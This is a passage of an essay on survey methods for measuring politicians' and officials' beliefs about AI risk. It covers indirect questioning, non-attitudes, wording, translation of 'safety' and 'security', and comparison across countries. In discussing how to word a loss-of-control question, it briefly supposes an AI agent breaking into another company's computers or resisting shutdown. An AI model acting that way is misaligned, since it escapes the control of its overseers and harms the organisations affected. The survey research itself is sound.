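If 45 of 100 members say "yes", the estimate is (45% − 1/6) × 3/2 = 42.5%. Multiplying by 3/2 also multiplies the sampling error, so the margin of error rises from about 10 points for a direct question to about 15. Getting back to a 10-point margin takes 216 respondents.

The method assumes that people follow the instructions, but it is awkward to say "yes" to a statement you disagree with because of a die roll. Suppose 44% of members truly agree, but a fifth of members say "no" whatever they roll. About 37% will then say "yes", and the formula gives an estimate of 30%. That is 14 points too low, while the error the method was meant to remove was probably under 10 points.

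In *Studying honest answers to sensitive issues in politics*, Pitsch and Wenzelburger used randomised response on current and former members of Germany's national and regional parliaments in 2024. Each respondent picked one of five random numbers and kept it secret. Its last digit determined whether they were asked if they had adapted their votes to serve lobby groups in return for some advantage, or asked something trivial, such as whether a week has seven days. The researchers split the sample into two groups with different chances of getting each question, so that they could correct for people who ignored the instructions.

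The survey got replies from 273 serving members (11.4%) and 160 former ones (18.8%). An estimated 18.5% had adapted their votes to gain an advantage for their party, 10.5% for personal financial gain and 5.7% for other personal benefits, such as access to networks. Each estimate came from 276 to 330 answers and had a margin of roughly 9 points either way. Between 12% and 27% of respondents apparently did not follow the instructions.

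The published counts don't fit these estimates. On access to networks, each politician in one group had a 60% chance of getting a question whose answer was "yes" and a 30% chance of getting the real question. If 5.7% had honestly said "yes" to the real question, at most about 62% of the group should have answered "yes", but 84 of 104 (81%) did. The researchers weighted the answers by sex, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so either the printed probabilities or the estimates are probably wrong. It is best not to quote the percentages until someone has resolved this. The study does show that hundreds of politicians will tolerate the method.

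Pitsch and Wenzelburger also asked directly about colleagues. On average, respondents guessed that 52.5% of members of their parliament had adapted their votes for party advantage, but that only 32.1% of members of their own party had. Asking about colleagues is a simple way to make it easier to answer honestly, and a survey could ask Holm what share of her colleagues privately worry about AI. But her answer would partly reflect what she thinks of the other parties.

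An endorsement experiment measures how people feel about a person or organisation. The pollster asks members to rate a policy, such as compulsory testing of the largest AI models, from 1 to 5, and tells a random half that a particular AI company supports it. If that half rates the policy 0.5 points lower on average, the company's support puts members off, and the pollster has learned this without anyone having to criticise the company. Naming the party leader instead would measure how much members follow the party line, provided the leader actually supports the policy. With 100 respondents and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is 0.39 points, so the method would detect only large effects. It also can't estimate how many members believe that people could lose control of AI.

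### When an indirect question is worth it

| Method | Margin of error with 100 replies | Replies needed for a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 10 points | About 100 |
| Randomised response, two thirds answering truthfully | 15 points | About 220 |
| List experiment | 39 points | About 1,540 |
| Endorsement experiment | 0.39 on a five-point scale | Does not give a percentage |

An indirect question is worth asking only if the bias it removes is larger than the noise it adds. For a list experiment with the figures above, the number of respondents must exceed roughly 37,500 divided by the square of the bias in percentage points. If strategic answering distorts a direct question by 10 points, the list experiment becomes more accurate at about 375 respondents, and if the distortion is 5 points, at about 1,500. With 100 respondents, the distortion would have to be more than 19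 points. Blair and colleagues also conclude that list experiments are far less accurate than direct questions at typical sample sizes, even when they are free of bias.

A single legislature will rarely provide enough replies for a list experiment. With about 100 replies, the best choice is usually a direct question on a form that nobody can trace. Randomised response is better once the expected distortion passes about 6 points, but only if nearly everyone follows the instructions. The method suits a few pointed questions, such as whether a member disagrees with the party's position on AI, better than a whole questionnaire.

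List experiments need pooled samples. The United States has 7,355 state legislators, so getting 1,540 replies would require a response rate of 21%, about ten times that of the 2021 AI survey. Local officials are a more realistic target, since CivicPulse's AI surveys in 2022 and 2023 reached 1,028 of them in total. A list experiment on that many people would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

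Pooling is a drawback for forecasters, who usually want to know about a particular parliament or committee. A list experiment across 50 states could show that legislators in general hide their worries about AI, but not whether those in Texas do. Its main use may be to estimate the typical gap between direct and indirect answers once, so that researchers can judge how far to trust the direct answers they collect in smaller surveys.

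## Do the questions capture a settled belief?

Indirect questions can uncover a belief that an official is hiding, but only if the official has one. An official who has never thought about losing control of AI can answer honestly, on a form that can't be traced to them, and still give a number that would have been quite different the day before.

Philip Converse, an American political scientist, called answers that don't reflect a settled belief "non-attitudes". In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he analysed interviews with the same group of Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, people's 1956 answers predicted their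 1958 and 1960 answers about equally well. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1956 answers should have predicted the 1958 answers better.

Converse inferred that a minority held firm opinions and that everyone else answered more or less at random. If 30 people in 100 have firm opinions and the other 70 toss a coin each time they are asked, about 65 will take the same side twice (the 30, plus 35 by luck).

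In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Christopher Achen argued instead that much of the instability came from vague questions, which someone with a steady opinion may answer differently on different days. Better questions about AI risk would fix much of the problem if Achen is right, but not if Converse is right and the opinions don't exist.

Officials probably have fewer non-attitudes than the public on familiar issues. Converse found that candidates for Congress held much more consistent sets of opinions than voters did. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) found that government officials' factual beliefs were consistently more accurate than the public's, but no less divided by party. But AI was still unfamiliar to many officials when Hatz and colleagues surveyed them in 2022 and 2023. Among local officials, 54% did not feel informed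 enough to make decisions about it, and most did not expect to have to.

### What to do with "don't know"

On several of Hatz and colleagues' questions, between 20% and 26% of officials answered "don't know". This is reassuring, because officials with no opinion could have picked an answer at random instead. But Hatz and colleagues scored "don't know" as a neutral answer, so an official who is confident that AI will leave inequality unchanged gets the same score as one who has no idea.

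This can create a trend out of nothing. Suppose officials rate their pessimism about AI from 1 to 5, and those with an opinion average 4.0 in both 2022 and 2023. If "don't know" answers fall from 30% to 15% because more people have heard of ChatGPT, the overall average rises from

*0.70 × 4 + 0.30 × 3 = 3.70* to *0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 3 = 3.85*

even though nobody who had an opinion changed it. The rise of 0.15 is about half the size of the shifts towards pessimism that Hatz and colleagues estimated, which were between 0.27 and 0.31. So some of those shifts could have come from officials forming an opinion for the first time. A forecaster would want to know this, because a newly formed opinion is probably easier to change than an old one.

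The regulation question may also hide the fact that some officials had no opinion. Although 19% are recorded as choosing "don't know", the question may not have offered that option. If it didn't, officials with no view had to choose another answer, and some of them may be among the 74% who supported regulation in 2023. Anyone who reuses that figure should check whether the questionnaire included "don't know".

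"Don't know" doesn't always mean that someone has no opinion, since a cautious minister may say it to avoid committing to a number. A survey can address this by asking people who answer "don't know" a second question, "If you had to guess, what would you say?", and reporting the results with and without the guesses.

### A 33% chance of what?

The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed national security professionals, nearly all of whom had worked on AI in some form, so they should have fewer non-attitudes than almost any other group of officials. Their estimates of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years still varied widely. The median was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the answers clustered towards both ends. The median may therefore be a number that few respondents chose.

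Respondents also estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Only 26% put it at 10% or higher, while 87% put the chance of loss of control that high. If the same people answered both questions, at least six in ten gave loss of control at least a 10% chance and a catastrophe less than that, even though the catastrophe question covered 14 more years. They must have been thinking of a loss of control that usually does limited damage.

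Other respondents may have meant something much worse. "Outside human control" could describe an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers for an afternoon, or a system that nobody can ever switch off. Under the first reading, the incidents that became public just after the survey closed would already count, and the right answer would be 100%. Someone who answered 15% and someone who answered 75% may therefore expect the same future and have only understood the question differently.

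The answer format may have widened the gap between the two results. Respondents to the catastrophe question chose from a list of ranges, at least two of which were below 5%. Such a list can lead respondents to think that small numbers are normal, while a blank box gives no such cue.

The survey's questions about timing included a test of whether answers were coherent. For each milestone, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it happening. An answer of 2035, 2030 and 2050 is incoherent, because an event with a 50% chance of happening by 2030 must have at least a 50% chance of happening by 2035.

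Seventeen of the 111 respondents gave impossible sequences of this kind, and another two gave their years in exactly reverse order, which together is about one in six. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put the two reversed forecasts in the right order. For the other 17 respondents, they kept only the 50% year in the analysis.

That was a reasonable choice, but the 50% years of people who misunderstood the format may not mean much either. Dropping those 17 people wouldn't overturn the main finding on timing, that 63% of respondents expected AI with human-level abilities by 2032. If all 111 answered, that is 70 people, and the share without the 17 would be between 56% and 74%, depending on how many of the 17 expected it by 2032.

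The 33% figure can't be tested this way, because respondents gave only one number and any number from 0 to 100 would pass. The errors in the timing answers may have occurred only because percentiles are hard to use, but they still show that experienced professionals will answer questions they haven't fully understood. Some of them may have done so on the loss-of-control question.

The survey showed everyone the options in the same order, which affects the questions with lists more than those where respondents typed a number. For example, two threats tied for third place at 39%, and if the one listed first gained a few points from its position, that would be enough to hide a real difference. Shuffling the options for each respondent would have spread any such advantage evenly, with little extra work.

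Some of the instability probably reflects real changes in belief. Several respondents said their forecasts had shortened in recent months, and Anthropic launched its Claude Mythos 5 model on 9 June, midway through the survey. Comparing answers from before and after that date would be an easy way to check whether the launch affected them, though with about 111 answers only a large shift would be detectable.

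### Do most of them think the risk is too high?

The survey's most quotable result is that 61% of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. This figure combines answers to the catastrophe question and a second question, which asked for the highest chance of catastrophe worth tolerating for the advantages of leading in AI. On the second question, 35% chose a limit below 1%, 26% chose 5% or higher, and 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

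Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a concrete answer to both questions. Here is how they divide:

| Estimated risk compared with the acceptable limit | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

The 61% is therefore 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. If the other 55 had also answered, the share could have been anywhere from 31% to 80%. People willing to give numbers for both questions may also differ from those who aren't.

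Tkeshelashvili and colleagues state the base correctly in their executive summary, but they overstate the results elsewhere in the report. In one chart's heading, they write that "most experts" place the risk above their own threshold, but only 45% of the 56 did. In the discussion of key findings, they write that most respondents believe that risk "right now" exceeds their threshold, although the question was about the period up to 2050.

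The nine people in the middle row chose the same range for the risk they estimated and the risk they would accept, so their answers don't show whether they think the risk is too high. For example, someone who estimated a 2% risk and would accept 4% gave the same answers as someone who estimated 4% and would accept 2%. The report's main text calls the limit the most risk that society should accept, but a chart caption describes it as a level of risk that would be unacceptable. If respondents understood it as the caption does, all nine estimated a risk in a range they had called unacceptable, and the share who think the risk is too high is 61%. Otherwise, the share is somewhere between 45% and 61%.

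The safest summary is that about half of the respondents willing to answer both questions expect more risk than they would accept, which is still striking for a group of mostly current and former government employees.

### Why 2032 and 2050 can both be right

The survey respondents' median best guess for the arrival of "AGI-like" systems was 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and the survey defined these systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel about a different milestone, and it published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events.

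| | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | National security professionals | Experts and superforecasters |
| When | 30 April to 15 July 2026 | April and May 2026 |
| Milestone | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Median answer | 2032 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
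| Condition | None | Assuming it happens this century |

The medians are 15 to 18 years apart. News can't explain much of the gap, since the surveys overlapped in time. The condition in the last row can't explain it either, because excluding the possibility that the milestone comes after 2100 or never makes the panel's dates earlier.

The definitions probably explain a lot of the gap. "Human-level" could mean as good as an average person, while the panel's milestone requires AI to beat someone better than nine in ten of their fellow professionals. The panel also had to consider every occupation, so a single one where AI lagged, such as trial lawyer or diplomat, would delay the date. A respondent asked about "all domains" is unlikely to consider them one by one, even though the phrase sounds just as demanding. Among AI researchers drawn from a single population, replacing "every task" with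 "every occupation" moved the expected date from 2047 to 2116. Wording alone can therefore produce a larger gap than this one.

The respondents also differed, so the two surveys can't show how much of the gap comes from the definitions. Security professionals may expect faster progress than superforecasters do. To separate the two effects, someone would have to ask both groups the question under both definitions.

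Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters, and they take this as a sign that different groups expect the same leap in capability. They cite a model by the AI Futures Project and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the first "weakly general" AI system, which is an easier target than human-level ability in all domains. Comparing the respondents with the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, who are also professional forecasters, would have suggested a wide disagreement.

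The survey's figures for superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains, depend on which respondents are counted. The median date for reaching it was 2038, and 81% expected it within ten years of AGI, but 20 respondents said it would never happen. If all 111 people answered and the 81% is a share of all of them, at most 82% could have expected superintelligence at any date, so nearly everyone who did would have had to choose ten years or less. More likely, the 81% excludes the 20, which would mean that about 66% of all respondents expected superintelligence within ten years of AGI.

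Several respondents rejected the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". One wrote that they were not "useful constructs to inform policy", and others thought that companies adjust the definitions to attract investment. But a date from someone who finds the concept meaningless counts as much towards the median as any other date.

### Do officials change their answers when they hear from experts?

Policymakers can sincerely hold a belief and still change it. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee 2021) tested how much American officials change their views when they learn what researchers have concluded. The 690 participants were local and state officials from the CivicPulse sample. Lee is the same researcher who compared officials with the public.

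The experiment covered needle exchanges (which give drug users clean needles), a ban on genetically modified crops, and rent control. A random half of the officials assigned to each issue read one sentence about what university experts had concluded, for example that needle exchanges do not increase drug use. Everyone then estimated what share of experts held that view and rated their own support for the policy on a seven-point scale. Afterwards the other half read the same sentence and answered both questions again. Lee could compare the two halves, and compare the second half's answers before and after reading the sentence.

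This table shows how far policy views moved, on average, towards the experts' conclusion, converted from Lee's 0-to-1 scale to points on the seven-point scale.

| Issue | Between the two groups | Same people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges | 0.2 (not statistically significant) | 0.2 |
| Ban on genetically modified crops | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rent control | 0.5 | 0.3 |

These officials consistently moved towards the evidence. Random changes would have gone in both directions and roughly cancelled out, so the answers contained more than noise. The shifts were also small, which suggests that most officials had a view that one sentence couldn't overturn.

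When people answered the same question before and after being given an expert's conclusion, their answers shifted no more than answers differed between the two groups, whose members had no earlier answer to revise. This suggests that people did not change their answers just because they felt they were supposed to.

Republicans and Democrats changed their views by similar amounts, even when the evidence was awkward for their party. Lee warns in the online appendix that this doesn't rule out partisan bias, because officials who already agreed with the experts had less room to change. Leaving out legislative staff made little difference to the results. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* and found it almost perfectly replicable. That confirms Lee's calculations but doesn't test whether a new sample of officials would respond the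 same way.

A later experiment found larger effects. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes how a team led by Daniel Bergan showed 232 elected local officials strong or weak evidence about policies such as cash assistance and self-defence laws. Strong evidence, from several large studies, raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale. Weak evidence, such as a news story about one small programme, had almost no effect. Officials who only wanted to please the researchers would have had little reason to respond differently to the two.

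AI risk is a harder case for two reasons. In Lee's sample, at least 69% of officials at every level of government had some prior knowledge of each issue, whereas most local officials felt poorly informed about AI, so a single briefing could move their answers further. There is also no agreed conclusion about AI for officials to move towards. Marit Holm, the fictional member of parliament, took her 20% from a briefing she found convincing. If the speaker had been a researcher who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated, Holm might have said 2%, and a survey that week would have recorded that as her belief.

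Lee asked his questions again immediately, so his experiment doesn't show whether the officials still held their new views a month later. A forecaster therefore can't tell from it whether the officials changed their positions or only responded briefly to a good presentation.

### Rewriting a vague question

Many surveys would measure loss of control with a question like this one:

> How likely is it that AI will operate outside human control within the next ten years?

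A more precise version could be:

> How likely is it that, by 31 December 2036, an AI system will keep running for at least 30 days after the organisation responsible for it has tried to shut it down? Count only cases that a national government has publicly confirmed. Give a number from 0 to 100, or tick "I have not formed a view on this".

| Vague wording | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | Could mean one system or most of them | "An AI system", so one is enough |
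| "Operate outside human control" | Covers both an afternoon's escape and a permanent one | Still running 30 days after an attempt to shut it down |
| "Within the next ten years" | The deadline depends on the day someone answers | A fixed date |
| Nothing about evidence | Nobody could say afterwards who was right | Confirmation by a national government |
| No way to decline | People without a view have to invent one | "I have not formed a view on this" |

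Answers to the precise question depend partly on trust in governments. An official who expects governments to cover up such an event should give a lower number than one who trusts them, even if both see the same danger. The question also leaves out the slow transfer of decisions from people to machines, in which nobody tries to shut anything down. That transfer was among the top three threats for 39% of the national security professionals. A survey meant to cover both the event and the slow transfer needs a separate question for each.

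Asking for the probability of the same event by the end of 2031 would add a consistency check, since it can't be higher than the probability by 2036. This would catch some people who make up their answers, but not those who keep their made-up answers consistent.

Researchers could also measure the effect of the wording by giving the vague question to a random half of respondents and the precise one to the rest. With 50 people in each half and a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between the two averages would have a margin of error of

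*1.96 × 30 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 11.8*

or about 12 percentage points. A gap larger than that would mean that officials' answers depended heavily on what they took "outside human control" to mean.

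## Can answers be compared across countries and languages?

Forecasters often want to compare countries, for instance to judge which government will regulate AI first. Researchers then have to translate their questions, and a question that is precise in English can become vague in Chinese or German. Good translation doesn't guarantee comparable answers, because officials in two countries can understand a question the same way and still use a five-point scale differently.

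### "Safety", "security" and "risk"

Engineers who write in English usually separate safety from security. acatech's *Safety & Security*, a booklet from Germany's national academy of engineering, describes safety as protecting the surroundings from an object, and security as protecting the object from deliberate attack. In a car, faulty brakes are a safety problem, and a lock that a thief can open with a laptop is a security problem.

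Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) note in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse.

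The institute remained interested in AI systems that cause harm without criminal misuse. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister warned that risks may come "from the models themselves" and called the institute critical to dealing with them. In Britain, "AI security" can therefore include loss of control, which many people elsewhere would call "AI safety". A pollster who asked MPs about "AI safety" in 2024 and "AI security" in 2026 couldn't tell whether a difference in their answers came from the new wording or from a change in their views.

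Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In *此安全非彼安全*, Zhao (2026) complains that "safety-security co-assurance", a method of checking both properties together, becomes "*anquan-anquan* co-assurance" in Chinese. Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, wants engineers to call security *anbao*, a word associated with guarding and protection. But Chinese laws and standards already use *anquan* for both, so a survey that used *anbao* today would confuse many officials.

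*Anquan* also covers political matters. According to the Shanghai-based magazine Sixth Tone, in AI the word can refer to human control over the technology or to cybersecurity and "content security". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a Chinese standard listing 31 main risks that AI service developers must guard against. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", including content that undermines national unity. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. In one set of sample questions linked to the standard, Taiwan's democratisation counts as a threat to national unity.

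Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that Chinese policy documents have started to include international concerns, such as existential risk, under *anquan*. His colleague Scott Singer cites a December 2024 pledge by 17 Chinese companies as evidence that developers in both countries think alike about catastrophic risks. China Media Project replies that ten of those companies also contributed to the standard. Both sides could be right, because a list of 31 risks can cover both runaway AI and dissent. A Chinese official who ranks AI *anquan* as a top priority in a survey could therefore be thinking of either.

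Word order can also mislead. China's counterpart to the Western institutes is called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English, but the Chinese name given in Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts development first, meaning roughly "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, from the Chinese standards committee TC260, uses "safety" in its title, but its first principle calls for equal emphasis on development and "security".

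French has two words for safety and security, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but French speakers don't agree on which is which. *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle*, a definition from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, uses *sûreté de fonctionnement* for safety, where there is no attacker. The UK government's *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (2025), the official French edition of the International AI Safety Report, has *sûreté* on its cover and *sécurité* in a running header. A French template from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a heading on "Sécurité et Sûreté" reports. This looks like "Safety and Security" translated in the same order, which would make *sécurité* the word for safety, the reverse of ANSSI's usage.

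France's AI institute has *sécurité* in its name, but LNE (2025), the national testing laboratory, counts it among the world's AI Safety Institutes. Campus France, which promotes French higher education, describes the institute in English as devoted to the "evaluation and safety of AI".

German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both "safety" and "security", and that word is the full title of acatech's German original of the booklet. In June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to set up an institute that Bitkom (2026), the digital industry association, calls a "KI-Sicherheitsinstitut" in German and an "AI Security Institute" in English. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* uses "Safety" in the headline and "Security" in the first sentence.

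The German institute's work, like its name, is hard to define. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) write in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that the council's decision seems to concern mainly cybersecurity, while on the first team one agency covers security and another covers safety.

"Risk" has apparent equivalents in Chinese (*fengxian*), French (*risque*) and German (*Risiko*), but the word can be ambiguous even in English. acatech defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how bad it would be, and Zhao cites an international standard with the same definition. A legislator asked whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is "high", however, may consider only the probability, and one who thinks the probability is 1% could reasonably answer either way. Asking for the probability of a described event avoids this ambiguity, as long as every language version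 uses the same format. acatech reports that people are more cautious about "one in a hundred people" than about "1 per cent".

Describing the event also avoids most of the problems with the other two words. For example, the rewritten question about a failed shutdown doesn't need a word for safety.

### Translating a questionnaire

Researchers traditionally check a translation by back-translation. One person translates the English question into Chinese, for example, a second translates it back without seeing the original, and the researcher compares the two English versions. This catches omissions and mistakes, but it can miss a difference in concept. The "safety" in "AI safety" becomes *anquan*, which a back-translator who knows the subject will turn back into "safety". The two English versions then match, even though the Chinese respondent may have been thinking of censorship.

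Back-translation can also suggest an error in a correct translation. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) quotes the responsible minister in English as praising the "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security". The French version uses the official French name, "Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle". Someone probably translated the quotation from French and chose "Security" instead of "Safety". A researcher who saw only the English result would look for the error in the French name.

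Many survey researchers now prefer team translation. The European Social Survey, which polls the public across Europe, uses a version with five steps. Here is how it might work for the question "How likely is it that AI will operate outside human control?" in German:

| Step | Who does what | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | Two translators work separately | One writes *ohne menschliche Kontrolle*, the other *sich der menschlichen Steuerung entzieht* (escapes human steering) |
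| Review | The translators compare versions with a survey expert and an AI specialist | The specialist points out that *Kontrolle* can mean an inspection, as in *Passkontrolle*, a passport check |
| Adjudicate | One person makes the final choice | She chooses *Steuerung* |
| Pretest | A few people like the respondents explain the question in their own words | Two of six aides think it is about driverless cars, so the team adds a sentence |
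| Document | The team writes down its choices and reasons | Whoever repeats the survey in 2028 keeps the same wording |

Back-translation would not reveal the problem with the first version, because it would give "without human control", which looks perfect. *Kontrolle* has a second meaning that English "control" mostly lacks, and people notice it only by discussing the German wording. French *contrôle* has the same double meaning.

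Pretests use up respondents, which matters when there are only a few hundred legislators. Aides and former members can take the pretests instead, because pretests check how people understand the question, not what legislators believe.

### Does a question work the same way in two countries?

Even a well-translated question may relate to the underlying attitude differently in each country. Statisticians describe that relation with an equation:

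*answer = τ + λ × attitude + e*

The attitude is what the official really feels, for example how worried they are about AI on an unobserved scale from 0 to 10. The loading, λ, is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one point. The intercept, τ, is the answer expected from someone whose attitude is zero, and *e* is random noise. Measurement invariance means that the question has the same loading and intercept in every country compared.

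Suppose that in both countries A and B left-wing legislators have an average worry of 8 and right-wing legislators 4. In country A the intercept is 1 and the loading is 0.3, so the left averages 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.4 on the survey's five-point scale. The table shows what a survey would find in country B, ignoring noise:

| Country B's question | Left | Right | Compared with A, B's legislators seem |
|---|---|---|---|
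| Same intercept and loading as in A | 3.4 | 2.2 | The same, correctly |
| Higher intercept (1.8) | 4.2 | 3.0 | More worried |
| Lower loading (0.15) | 2.2 | 1.6 | Less worried and less divided by party |

In the second row, the gap between the parties is still 1.2 points, as in A, so equal loadings are enough to compare relationships, such as how strongly party predicts worry. Comparing averages also requires equal intercepts.

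To test for invariance, researchers ask several questions about the same attitude, ideally four or more. If officials in countries A and B who give similar answers to most of the questions differ sharply on one, that question probably works differently in the two countries. The test can't detect a shift that affects every question equally. If officials in B add half a point to all their answers, the data look the same as if they were really more worried.

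Small legislatures rarely allow the test. Methodologists often recommend a couple of hundred respondents per country, and a parliament with 150 seats couldn't supply them even if every member replied. Suppose 15% of its members answer, about the same share as in the earlier example of 100 replies from 650 seats. That is 23 people. If answers have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error for the difference between the two parliaments' averages on one question is

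*1.96 × √(1/100 + 1/23) = 0.45*

or almost half a point on a five-point scale. A test on samples this small will usually find no significant difference in loadings or intercepts, and a careless researcher could report this as proof that the question is comparable.

A better approach is to test the translations on a larger group that speaks the same languages, such as local councillors, and then ask members of parliament the questions that pass. This assumes that both groups understand the questions the same way, which is plausible for most wording but less so for technical terms.

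### Britain and Japan

A survey of the public shows that differences between countries are hard to interpret even with thousands of respondents. In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) asked people in Britain and Japan in November 2024 how much they supported two uses of AI in politics, from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). They analysed answers from 990 British and 2,117 Japanese respondents.

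| | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Average support for AI helping parliamentarians decide | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| Average support for AI or robots deciding for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |
| Change in support for AI helping, per step to the right on a 0–10 scale | +0.05 | −0.003 |
| Change in support for AI deciding, per step to the right | +0.04 | −0.02 |

The results in Pickering and colleagues' article suggest that in Britain ideology predicts support for AI that helps parliamentarians, while in Japan it barely does. The British result is solid but modest, with about half a point more support at the right end of the ideology scale than at the left. Pickering and colleagues also write that support in Japan is higher on the left. But the Japanese figures are too close to zero to show a direction, and the researchers say elsewhere in the article that ideology had no significant effect there.

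Even comparing these slopes assumes that the AI questions and the left–right scale have equal loadings in both countries. "Right" may not mean the same thing in each, since the Japanese left and right have traditionally divided more over defence and the constitution than over economics. Pickering and colleagues speculate that conservative Britons associate AI with growth while conservative Japanese see it as disruptive.

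The averages are harder to compare. On all seven of the survey's other rating scales, which cover ideology, trust, risk-taking and feelings about AI, Japanese answers were less spread out than British ones. Japanese respondents may differ less from one another, or they may avoid the ends of a scale, a habit that survey researchers have often reported in Japan. That habit would pull low averages up towards the middle and make the Japanese public look more open to AI than it is. The survey also asks only one question about each use of AI, so nobody can test whether Japanese and British respondents with the same opinion would give the same answer on average.

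The comparison within each country is more robust. Both publics prefer AI that helps politicians over AI that replaces them, and a habit of choosing middling answers would shrink that gap without reversing it. Pickering and colleagues also note a lack of systematic data on what members of parliament think about AI, so nobody knows whether Japanese legislators would answer as the public does.

### Anchoring vignettes

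Researchers can correct for different uses of a scale by asking everyone to rate the same fixed cases. Each case is an anchoring vignette, a short description of an invented person. A survey of officials' concern about AI could describe three:

- Anna thinks AI raises some questions, but she has never brought them up at work.
- Ben reads about AI accidents most weeks and has asked for a briefing on them.
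- Carla believes AI could kill millions of people and has dropped her other work to prevent it.

Respondents rate how concerned Anna, Ben and Carla are, from 1 to 5, and then rate themselves. Here are the answers of two fictional officials:

| Person rated | Moreau's rating | Weber's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 |
| Carla | 5 | 4 |
| Themselves | 4 | 3 |

Moreau and Weber both placed themselves above Ben and below Carla. Moreau's 4 makes her look more concerned than Weber, who gave himself a 3, but all her ratings are one point higher than his. Three vignettes create seven possible positions (below Anna, level with Anna, between Anna and Ben, and so on), and both officials are in the fifth. They could still differ somewhat, because the gap between Ben and Carla is wide.

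The correction can change which country ranks higher. In a comparison published in 2004 by the political scientist Gary King and colleagues, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did. After King's team adjusted the answers using vignettes, the order reversed.

The method depends on two assumptions. The first is response consistency, which means that people use the scale for themselves as they use it for the vignettes. Politicians may violate it because they have an image to protect when they rate themselves but not when they rate the vignettes. Marit Holm, the fictional member of parliament who hardly worries about AI but gave an alarming speech about it, might rate Anna, Ben and Carla honestly but rate herself to match the speech. Comparing her rating with the vignettes would then overstate her concern.

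The second assumption is vignette equivalence: everyone sees the same level of concern in each description. Ben looks only mildly interested to officials whose ministry requests briefings on everything, but alarmed to officials whose ministry requests them only in a crisis. Translation can also break this assumption, if the Chinese for "AI accidents" suggests offensive chatbot answers to one official and a factory explosion to another. If officials in one country often rate Ben above Carla, the vignettes aren't working as intended there, but getting the order right doesn't prove that officials everywhere see the same gap in concern between the two.

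Three vignettes also add three questions, which is a lot to ask in a survey of busy people, so they make most sense for one or two central questions that use a scale of worry or concern. Vignettes are less necessary for numerical probabilities, because 20% is the same number in every language, although people can still differ in how readily they give extreme numbers.

### What existing surveys of politicians do

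Researchers have surveyed politicians across countries for decades, mostly about ideology, representation and European integration. They rely mainly on a common questionnaire to make the answers comparable.

The University of Salamanca's survey of Latin American legislators interviews them face to face with largely the same questions in each country. Most of the region's legislatures work in Spanish, which removes much of the translation problem, but legislators may still understand the same word differently. In a country with a strong left-wing party, a legislator may call a position "centrist" that would count as left-wing in a neighbouring country. The survey asks legislators to place themselves and the parties on a left–right scale. Within a country, the party placements work rather like vignettes because legislators rate the same parties. Most parties exist in only one country, so the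 placements can't link two countries unless legislators in both rate some of the same people or organisations.

The Comparative Candidates Survey questions people who stood for parliament. National teams translate a shared core of questions and send them out after their own country's election, so the surveys take place in different years. The difference in timing does little harm to comparisons of how candidates see the job, but it would do a lot of harm to comparisons of their views on AI. Another project surveyed members of 73 national and regional parliaments in 15 countries between 2009 and 2012. An AI survey spread over three years like that could have reached one parliament before ChatGPT's release and another well after it.

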